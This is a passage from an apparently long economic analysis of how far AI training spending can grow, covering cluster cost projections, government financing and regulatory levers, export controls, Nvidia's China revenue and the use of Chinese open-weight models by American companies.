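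Anthropic could use Colossus 1 only because xAI gave it up, so the deal did not add any compute. One developer can train a larger model this year by paying higher prices, but developers can't all do this at once until factories increase output.

GATE, an economic model of AI automation developed at Epoch AI, includes this effect as a rising marginal cost, meaning that each additional unit of compute costs more than the last when investors try to buy a great deal at once. A simple formula shows how that works, though the exponent here is only an example. Suppose the total cost of buying a quantity Q in one year is

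C(Q) = c × Q^1.5.

Doubling the budget then buys 2^(1/1.5), or 1.59, times as much compute. The average price rises by 26 per cent, about as much as rental prices rose in early 2026. The marginal cost is 1.5 times the average, so a buyer who looks only at the average price underestimates the cost of expanding.

Even with costs that rise in this way, the optimal immediate investment in AI under GATE is $25 trillion. Epoch AI's lead-time article calls this result dubious. The sum is 25 times the present yearly capex and about four fifths of American GDP. Under the formula above, it would buy 8.5 times as much compute at nearly three times the price per unit. In reality the extra money would probably buy very little in its first year, whereas a price curve assumes that more compute is for sale at some price. GATE does not explicitly represent steps that have to happen one after another, such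 as building a factory before making chips in it.

Any estimate that divides a budget by the price of a chip has the same weakness, including the one for the $732 billion national project. Such an estimate is reasonable for a buyer that takes a small share of supply or orders several years ahead, but it fails for one that wants most of the world's chips next year.

### The largest cluster by 2030

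The record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 started with about 100,000 H100s. The table extends that trend, assuming that chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year and that a gigawatt continues to cost $40 billion.

| End of year | H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Acquisition cost | Amortised cost of a 100-day run |
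|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.6 million | 1.3 GW | $50 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2028 | 17 million | 7 GW | $280 billion | $19 billion |
| 2030 | 190 million | 39 GW | $1.5 trillion | $110 billion |

The first row is close to what companies are building, since xAI's target for Colossus 2 is 1.4 million. The second would cost well over a third of the combined 2026 investment of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, although the owner could spread the cost over several years. The third is not credible as a single site because it would need five times as much power as the world's largest nuclear plant produces. A developer could connect several sites for one run, but they would still cost $1.5 trillion.

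Some older projections already look too low. Pilz and colleagues expected the leading system of mid-2030 to have about two million chips, with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, and to cost $200 billion. On the seven-month trend, that capacity would arrive early in 2029. Aschenbrenner's cost forecasts for 2026 and 2028 still look reasonable, but his forecast of 100 gigawatts for 2030 looks too high, partly because chips now do much more work per watt.

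Epoch AI's lead-time forecast covers all the compute that one developer uses, which need not be in one place. OpenAI used over $15 billion worth in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the total would pass $1 trillion around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. In a simple version of the calculation, the first tenfold increase takes a year longer than the trend and the next takes two years longer. This gives 2033, so delays in Epoch's forecast seem to build up faster than that.

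Its starting growth rate is now out of date. OpenAI's compute spending is on course to triple in 2026, and Anthropic's is growing fourfold. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling each year, it would reach $1 trillion in 2029. The slowdown predicted from lead times has not appeared, but it could still come later. Most projects under way in 2026 are at the stage with lead times of two or three years, and the wait for new chip factories would come after that.

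The two leading developers also cannot keep increasing their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with a fifth of it and grow a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply, and total capex would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. If capex only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, a quarter of today's American GDP.

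### The largest run by 2030

The size of the largest run depends on world supply, one developer's share of it, and how much of that share goes to the run. If capex stayed flat after 2026 and chips improved by 30 per cent a year, chipmakers would sell the equivalent of about 33 million H100s in 2026 and about 270 million between 2027 and 2030. If one developer controlled a fifth of those, a run using a tenth of its fleet for 100 days would reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 200 times a typical large Claude run. It would cost around $5 billion in hardware at 2030 prices.

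If sales instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the same shares would allow a run of 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. But to pay for that, spending would have to nearly double every year and reach about $14 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030. A run that large now looks attainable only if sales grow about that fast or a developer puts nearly all of its compute into it.

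The factor with the widest range is the share of its compute that a developer chooses to give a single run. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken no more than 3 per cent of Anthropic's compute for 100 days at the end of 2025. With flat capex, the leading developer of 2030 could reach only about 6 × 10^27 FLOP if it also gave its largest run 3 per cent, but 2 × 10^29 if it used its whole fleet. The larger figure is more than it would get from a tenth of its fleet after four years of nearly doubling investment.

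## How can governments move the ceiling without buying the compute?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the American government could guarantee loans for AI chips. OpenAI's expansion was going to cost more than $1 trillion, and nobody knew how long the equipment would stay useful. A guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing", Friar told an audience, according to Tom's Hardware, and it also lets a company pay for more of a project with debt. AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025) reports that Friar soon withdrew the idea. Officials ruled out a backstop within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

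### Loan guarantees

For chips, the lower interest rate matters less than the other effect Friar described. Suppose a company can spare $3 billion a year to repay a loan over four years, roughly the life of its chips. At 10 per cent interest it can borrow $9.5 billion. If a guarantee cuts the rate to 5 per cent, it can borrow $10.6 billion, only 12 per cent more. For a power plant that the company pays off over 20 years, the same cut would raise the loan from $25.5 billion to $37.4 billion.

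The share of a project's cost that lenders will cover matters much more. Suppose a developer has $4 billion of its own. If lenders will cover 60 per cent, it can build a $10 billion data centre. If they will cover 90 per cent because the government has promised to repay them, it can build a $40 billion one. Now suppose the project fails soon after opening and a buyer pays half of what it cost. With the $10 billion data centre, the developer loses its $4 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. With the $40 billion one, the developer still loses $4 billion, but the government covers the lenders' $16 billion loss.

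Under American budget rules, an agency must set aside the expected loss on a loan guarantee in advance. If the chance of failure were one in ten, $1.6 billion of public money would support $36 billion of lending. But that estimate could be far off, because AI projects depend on the same demand and would tend to fail together.

A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) accuses OpenAI of "privatizing profits and socializing losses" and lists earlier requests for tax credits and loans. Loan guarantees were already politically unpopular. In 2011 the solar company Solyndra went bankrupt after the Energy Department had guaranteed a $535 million loan to it. The administration was still willing to lend for AI's power supply. Less than two weeks after officials ruled out an AI backstop, the department announced a $1 billion loan to help reopen a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity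 Microsoft had agreed to buy.

### Shares, tax relief and purchase contracts

A government can also buy a company's shares, which gives the company money it never has to repay. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, so the deal added little to what Intel could expect to receive. The sum is also less than half the price of one cutting-edge chip factory. If the deal moves the ceiling, it will be by helping Intel survive as a possible alternative to TSMC and so eventually raising the limit on chip supply.

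Tax relief reaches far more of the industry. A law of July 2025 lets American companies deduct the full cost of equipment from taxable profit in the year they start using it. The servers and networking for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $26 billion, so at the 21 per cent federal tax rate the deduction saves $5.5 billion in the first year. Under the ordinary schedule, the owner would save only $1.1 billion that year and the rest over the next five. The total is the same, but at a 10 per cent return the earlier timing is worth about $800 million, or 3 per cent of the equipment's price. The law therefore helps a company's cash flow much more than it improves the return on a chip. It does little at first for an unprofitable developer, although a profitable cloud company can pass on some of the benefit in lower rents.

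A tax credit is more generous because it pays part of the price. The United States gives a 35 per cent credit for investment in chip factories, and in October 2025 OpenAI asked the government to extend it to the wider AI supply chain. Applied to all of the roughly $480 billion that the five largest spenders are investing in AI in the United States this year, the credit would cost the government $168 billion, which amounts to buying a third of the compute and letting the companies keep it.

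Purchase contracts work by assuring lenders that a company will have a reliable customer. In 1962 the American government bought practically every integrated circuit the country produced, mainly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen from $50 to about $2, and private buyers took most of the output. AI has not needed the government as a first customer. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, or up to $800 million in total. OpenAI alone expects to spend about 60 times that total on compute in 2026.

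### Permits and priority orders

Faster permits cost a government very little and can ease the supply limit, where companies are having the most trouble. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up reviews of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and to make federal land available. The Energy Department chose four sites, including Oak Ridge. A one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so a six-month wait to connect a finished one could cost its owner around $4 billion. But counties make most land-use decisions and state regulators oversee the local utilities, so a federal order can't clear every obstacle.

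The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a stronger tool: the power to make companies accept national defence orders and fill them before others, much as the AAA rating did for the atomic bomb. Epoch AI reports that the government invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic, and suggests using it to get power equipment for a national AI project.

Power equipment is a good target because it is slow to arrive but cheap compared with chips. Epoch AI estimates that 7.4 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity might cost about $8 billion, or $1.1 billion per gigawatt, compared with $40 billion for the data centre each gigawatt would supply. Moving a turbine order forward could therefore let a company make an investment nearly 40 times the turbine's price. Epoch AI also says the government could use the Act to requisition existing power plants, but that looks doubtful,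 since Congress let the Act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953. The president can still direct how suppliers allocate scarce materials. In either case another customer has to wait, and a government that took turbines from ordinary utilities while electricity bills were rising would lose political support.

### Approval and limits on growth

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it in early December 2026, and all three are still proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding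 federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The regulator could also impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Compute is an obvious input, so only this draft, of the three, could cap it directly by law.

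Requiring approval before release limits spending indirectly, by lowering what a developer expects to earn from a training run. Suppose a run costs $5 billion and the finished model would earn $8 billion. If the developer sees a 40 per cent chance that the regulator will refuse permission, expected earnings fall to $4.8 billion, which is less than the run costs. The regulator would then have lowered the willingness limit without refusing any model. The effect is weaker if the developer can still use a blocked model for its own research, which is one reason SAFE's rule on internal use matters.

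A government that caps compute directly has to decide what to measure. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, a rule that Trump revoked in January 2025. A cap on single runs at that level would have covered xAI's Grok 3, released in 2025, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4 × 10^26 operations. But it would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, which used less than 10^26 according to Jared Kaplan of Anthropic. A cap on a developer's total compute would be much harder to avoid, but it would also restrict how much the developer could serve customers. A limit on capability growth would cover better algorithms as well as bigger runs, but the regulator and developers would have to agree on how to measure capability, which nobody has managed to do very well.

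Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, and at that rate it would be eight times as large by then.

Passing any of this will be difficult. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). One proposal from July would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). A Senate draft combined a power to block models with a clause overriding state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington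 block unsafe models*, 2026). The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place. Sara Jacobs, one of SAFE's sponsors, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The executive branch has acted ahead of Congress. ArcaMax reports that Trump signed an order around the start of June 2026 setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current practice into law, which suggests that the reviews are less voluntary than they sound. A White House task force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

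### Refusing land and power, and going to court

State and local governments can stop a data centre by refusing it permission to build. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a statewide pause, for up to a year, while it writes rules on energy, water and the environment. The pause applies to data centres of at least 50 megawatts (Coen, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It halts about $10 billion of development (Bisnow, *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026), which would pay for a quarter of a gigawatt. New York had not attracted the very largest sites anyway (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026).

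Estimates of the national effect differ. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. For the second quarter it counts 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up at 2.3 gigawatts, against 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. The larger totals include every kind of opposition and probably many early proposals that would have failed or moved anyway. The smaller figure, which covers only formal bans, is 6 per cent of a year's new capacity. A delay of that size would be a nuisance to the industry but would hardly set a ceiling on its spending.

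Courts are another route, because a judge can order a company to stop without a new law. Claims Journal reported that on 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. A judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced and what work on them must stop, so a complete halt seems unlikely. A narrower order, or a long case with an uncertain result, could still make lenders more cautious.

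| Measure | What it would limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Release, internal use, growth in capabilities or inputs | Proposal, discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Release without approval | Proposal, introduced on 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models | Proposal, revised bill |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that a developer cannot shut down | Proposal, introduced in July |
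| New York's pause | New data centres of 50 megawatts or more | In force since July, for up to a year |
| Public Citizen's lawsuit | Further frontier development | Filed on 12 November |

### Is permission worth more than money?

One view is that a state sets the ceiling, whoever pays, as long as it can permit or forbid a company's work or rescue the company. The best evidence for this view is the American licensing order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already paid to train. The government didn't need a budget for this. How much a company can raise doesn't matter if it isn't allowed to sell the model, and investors who have seen one such order will allow for another.

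The opposing view is that governments will find these powers too damaging to use. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York acted, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill. Lawmakers in at least a dozen states have proposed moratoriums but made little progress. AI investment in the United States is worth about 1.5 per cent of GDP. A sudden stop would directly reduce GDP by less than that, because many of the chips are imported, but it would also lower share prices and therefore people's savings. Technology companies also argue that every data centre stopped in America helps China.

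These pressures weaken a county or a state far more than a national government. A developer that cannot build in New York can go to Texas, but if Washington forbids a project, the developer has to leave the country and may need an American licence to take its best chips. Rivalry with China is a better objection to a national limit, but it did not prevent the June order. Public opinion may be shifting too. Hashim and colleagues' publication commissioned a poll that found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

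Governments' power to rescue AI companies may also be stronger than the dispute over Friar's remark suggests. In September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down a $700 billion rescue of the financial system, then passed a revised version four days later. If lenders believe the government would rescue AI companies too, they will lend to them more cheaply now, and taxpayers will bear part of the risk even though no one has approved a guarantee. There is little sign of this belief so far, since weaker AI borrowers are paying more for their loans.

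For the largest companies in 2026, government permission seems to matter more than public money. They can already finance more compute than suppliers can deliver, so a federal guarantee would add little to their spending, while faster access to power could add a good deal. A refusal could stop a project of any size. But permission is much more effective at limiting spending than at raising it, because a government can forbid a $10 billion training run but cannot give a developer a reason to pay for one merely by allowing it.

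## Why would a divided world market change what a developer can afford?

A training run costs the same whether a thousand people or a billion use the finished model. The developer has to recover this fixed cost from all its customers together, so a $3 billion run works out at $30 each for 100 million customers but $60 each for 50 million. Serving half as many customers, however, takes only about half as many chips.

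Governments can take customers away from a developer by dividing the world into blocs, groups of countries that trade AI chips and services with each other and restrict that trade with outsiders. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it gave 18 close allies preferential access, capped the computing power that most other countries could import and almost closed trade with countries under arms embargoes. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. But decoupling, the separation of blocs' markets and supply chains, has continued by other means.

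### What medicines show about market size

Drug companies also pay large fixed costs before they can sell anything. It is hard to tell whether a big market causes more research, because good drugs create big markets too. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using changes in the American population. As the baby boomers aged, the market for young people's drugs shrank and the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew, for reasons unrelated to science.

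They found that a 1 per cent increase in the potential market, meaning the number of likely users and their incomes, led to 4 per cent more new drugs, not counting generic copies. Actual sales also rose by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in potential market, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to sales.

In the theoretical model that Acemoglu and Linn use, research spending equals the yearly profit from the leading drug minus a fixed amount, which depends on interest rates and on how hard the science is. For example, if the profit is $10 billion and the fixed amount is $4 billion, companies spend $6 billion on research. If half the market disappears, profit falls to $5 billion and research spending falls to $1 billion. Research stops if profit falls to $4 billion or less.

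Other estimates of the effect are much smaller. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues find that a 1 per cent larger market brings only about 0.25 per cent more new drugs, perhaps because companies have already made the easy discoveries. In *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins looked at the scientific research that comes before drug development and found no effect in the decade after Medicare Part D expanded drug coverage for older Americans. A commercial training run is closer to developing a drug than to basic science, so the first two studies are the better guide.

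Companies also respond to markets they expect to gain or lose. Acemoglu and Linn's results suggest that drug research responds 10 to 20 years before a change in market size. AI developers work much faster, but one that expected an export ban next year would have reason to cut its training budget now.

### A simple model of the training budget

The following model is an illustration rather than a forecast. Suppose a developer spends B on one training run. Before subtracting that cost, the finished model earns a total profit, with later years discounted, of

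s · A · B^a.

Here s is the share of the world market open to the developer, and A is a constant that reflects how much customers will pay. The exponent a, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much a bigger budget raises profit. Because a is below 1, each extra dollar of training adds less than the one before. The developer should stop when the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of profit, which gives a best budget of

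B = (a · s · A)^(1/(1−a)).

If a = 0.5 and A = 4, with money in billions of dollars, a developer with the whole market should spend $4 billion on training. It earns $8 billion before that cost and keeps $4 billion. With half the market, it should spend only $1 billion, and it keeps $1 billion. If it spent $4 billion anyway, it would only break even. Losing 15 per cent of the market would cut the best budget by 28 per cent, to about $2.9 billion.

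Patient investors would not prevent the fall, because the largest budget that avoids a loss also drops to a quarter, from $16 billion to $4 billion, when the market halves.

Decoupling can also make compute more expensive, for example by forcing a developer to buy from a less efficient chipmaker. If the price of compute rises by a factor of p, the best budget is multiplied by p^(−a/(1−a)). The amount of compute is multiplied by p^(−1/(1−a)), which is a larger drop because each remaining dollar buys less.

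| Value of a | Budget after losing 15% of the market | Budget after losing half the market | Budget if compute costs 25% more | Compute used if it costs 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −18% | −58% | −5% | −24% |
| 0.33 | −22% | −65% | −11% | −28% |
| 0.5 | −28% | −75% | −20% | −36% |
| 0.75 | −48% | −94% | −49% | −59% |

In every row the budget falls by more than the market does. If a developer with a = 0.5 lost 15 per cent of its market and paid 25 per cent more for compute, its budget would fall by 42 per cent and the size of its run by 54 per cent.

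The right value of a is uncertain. If the number of new drugs corresponds to B^a in the formula, Acemoglu and Linn's result implies a = 0.5 and that of Dubois and colleagues implies a = 0.2. Spending data offers another estimate, because a developer following the formula spends a fraction a of its profit before training costs on training. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had at least $13 billion of revenue left after paying for the compute that served customers, and it spent at least $4.5 billion on research compute. That suggests a value of about a third for its research programme as a whole. Subtracting salaries and other costs from the $13 billion would raise the estimate, but Anthropic is also spending to earn much higher revenue later, and accounting for that would lower it.

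A single Claude run costs under $90 million, less than 1 per cent of the same $13 billion. For a developer with runs that small, the formula gives a cut roughly in proportion to the lost market, and the bigger cuts would fall on its experiments.

### What could make up for lost customers

A divided market also keeps foreign rivals out. Suppose a developer has 30 per cent of the world market and its own bloc accounts for 85 per cent of world demand. If it loses every customer abroad, it needs about 35 per cent of the home market to earn as much as before. That seems achievable if the government has just banned some of its competitors. If the home bloc is only half the world market, the developer needs 60 per cent of it, which is much harder.

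Chinese chipmakers have benefited from this kind of protection. In August 2025 Nvidia warned that it might be shut out of China's market for data-centre chips. Fortune (2025) reported that shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose 10.4 per cent, and shares in Cambricon, which designs AI chips, rose 15.7 per cent.

Government customers could replace some foreign ones, but existing contracts are far too small. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so making up for a 15 per cent loss would take about $10 billion a year. Its 2025 Pentagon contract is worth at most $200 million in total.

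Rivalry could persuade a government to pay much more. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. No private company would have paid for three more systems when GPS was free. The American order that cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have a similar effect. Anthropic restored international access to the more widely used model on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, but the French president had already warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

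A government can get a developer to choose a larger run by covering only part of the cost. In the example above, the developer with half the market keeps $1 billion from a $1 billion run and nothing from a $4 billion run. A subsidy of slightly over $1 billion would be enough to make it choose the larger run, because customers would still pay for most of its cost.

However, governments also have a reason to spend too little. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes an option in which investors ignore some of the wider benefits of AI research and therefore underinvest. A government that counts only the benefits to its own bloc would also underinvest, though by less than a company that counts only its own profit.

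### Nvidia's lost sales in China

Nvidia is the clearest test so far of what happens when export controls close a large market. The United States introduced controls on advanced AI chips in 2022 and later tightened them. Nvidia's *Segment Information* gives its revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. These figures don't measure spending by AI developers, and they include gaming chips as well as hardware that Chinese companies may use abroad.

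| Nvidia's financial year, ending in January | Revenue from China-based customers | Total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Sales doubled despite the early controls, because Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could still export. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for one of these, the H20. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* records a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders the company no longer needed. Licences granted that August led to only about $60 million of H20 sales.

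If China had kept its 19 per cent share of Nvidia's revenue in the 2026 financial year, Nvidia would have sold about $47 billion there instead of $20 billion. The $27 billion difference is 11 per cent of what its total revenue would have been. The actual loss was probably smaller, because other customers were waiting for the chips that Nvidia did not sell to China.

Despite the loss, Nvidia's research spending rose by 44 per cent in the same year, from $12.9 billion to $18.6 billion. This is consistent with the market-size argument, because demand elsewhere grew so quickly. Nvidia spent 8.6 per cent of its revenue on research, so if research spending grows in proportion to revenue, $27 billion of extra sales would have paid for another $2.3 billion of research.

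The Chinese market then reopened briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October 2026, mostly because the rules for the H200 had been relaxed, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These sales were only 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter, which rose 103 per cent from a year earlier to $115.8 billion. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the forecast assumes no sales of computing chips to Chinese data centres.

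Nvidia can lose the Chinese market and still double its revenue because supply, not demand, limits its sales. In the simple model, a smaller market lowers only the willingness limit, so losing those customers would matter much more if chip production caught up with demand.

A stricter rule will test this. On 16 November 2026 the United States barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. That is 10–14 per cent of a year's data-centre revenue at the latest quarterly rate, close to the 15 per cent loss in the illustration. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, says that orders for newer chips will make up for the loss.

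China is also closing its market to Nvidia's chips. Washington approved sales of the H200 to 10 Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chipmakers. A policy change in Washington would therefore not be enough to restore Nvidia's sales in China.

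The leading American AI developers have less to lose in China than Nvidia did. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so their budgets already reflect the loss of that market. Further division would hurt them mainly if customers in Europe, the Gulf or elsewhere in Asia left too.

### The cost of duplicate supply chains

In 2020, before the AI boom, the Boston Consulting Group projected that American chipmakers would lose 16 per cent of their revenue within three to five years if the restrictions then in place on China continued, and 37 per cent under a complete ban on sales there. With a = 0.5, an AI developer that lost the same shares of its market would cut its training budget by 29 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. Nvidia's record since then shows how far a boom elsewhere can outweigh such losses, though it is weaker evidence about chipmakers that do not sell AI hardware.

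In 2021 BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, estimated that for every region to make all its own chips would take at least $1 trillion in extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. The SIA's members want access to foreign markets, so they had an interest in a high estimate. The $1 trillion also looks less prohibitive now that the AI industry invests nearly that much every year.

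AI chips would probably rise in price by less than other chips. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75 per cent, so its products cost only a quarter of their price to make. If production costs rose by half and Nvidia passed on the same dollar amount, its price would rise by 12.5 per cent. Servers and networks account for about two thirds of the cost of a data centre, so the whole site would cost about 8 per cent more. With a = 0.5, that would reduce the compute in the best training run by about 15 per cent.

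Those figures apply only if the bloc can still buy chips as good as Nvidia's. A bloc that has to develop its own pays the fixed cost of designing them a second time and recovers it from fewer buyers. It may also need more chips and electricity for the same training run.

### Chinese models inside American companies

It is much easier to divide the world market for chips than the market for models. Anyone can download the internal numbers of an open-weight model, adapt them and run the model on their own computers, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. The US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China investigated the use of these models in America. In November 2026 the committees' Republican chairs reported that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems (House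 Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

The investigators examined three companies. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model.

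Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing. A developer can therefore reach customers worldwide but have very little revenue for its next training run. The News reports that Chinese models lead usage rankings on Hugging Face and OpenRouter, but in the simple model only paying customers count towards s. The House Homeland Security Committee says that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute help the leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so Chinese developers may start to earn more from their global reach.

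American developers lose sales when companies choose free models, and may have to lower their prices for other customers. The loss from one company can be small. If Airbnb paid one cent for each of those exchanges and summaries, its annual bill would be about $1.2 million. Anysphere's choice probably costs American developers far more, because software companies are among their best customers.

Copying can also reduce the return on a training run. The committees cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce some of their abilities. If a cheap copy arrives after six months instead of a year, and the original earns little after that, the original developer's best budget falls by as much as if it had lost half the market.

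Chinese developers have benefited from American hardware too. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia cannot legally export to China. An export lawyer suggests that developers may have trained them in data centres outside China, which the November rule would now prevent.

The committees want to separate the markets further. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The committees point to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. Replacing a model may be easier. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded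 in a larger system would take six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

A wider ban would be hard to enforce because a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product without saying where it came from. A ban would do little direct damage to Chinese training budgets as long as most American users pay nothing for the models. American developers could gain some customers, but many companies would probably switch to a free American model if a good enough one existed.

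## How large a training budget could each bloc fund?

China's economy is two thirds the size of America's, but its companies invest only about a fifth as much in AI infrastructure, and the country has perhaps a ninth as much AI compute. Europe has a larger economy than China but even less compute. If all three spent the same share of GDP on a training run, their budgets would be fairly similar, but the number of chips they could use would differ much more.

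### What each bloc has

Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts the IMF's October forecasts, puts American GDP at $32.6 trillion in 2026 and Chinese GDP at $21.6 trillion. The European Union's GDP is about $22 trillion. Eastmoney's *IMF：日本GDP明年或被印度和英国超越 降至全球第六* (2026) puts Britain's at $4.3 trillion, so a bloc of the EU and Britain would have about $26 trillion. A bloc of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Taiwan would have about $70 trillion.

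The credit rating agency Moody's expects the six largest American hyperscalers to invest more than $785 billion in 2026 and leading Chinese technology companies about $140 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Both sums are capital expenditure, not training budgets. Europe has no hyperscaler of its own, and American companies do much of the building there.

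Compute is harder to compare. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. It adds that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency put China's capacity at 28 gigawatts a year earlier. All these figures include ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

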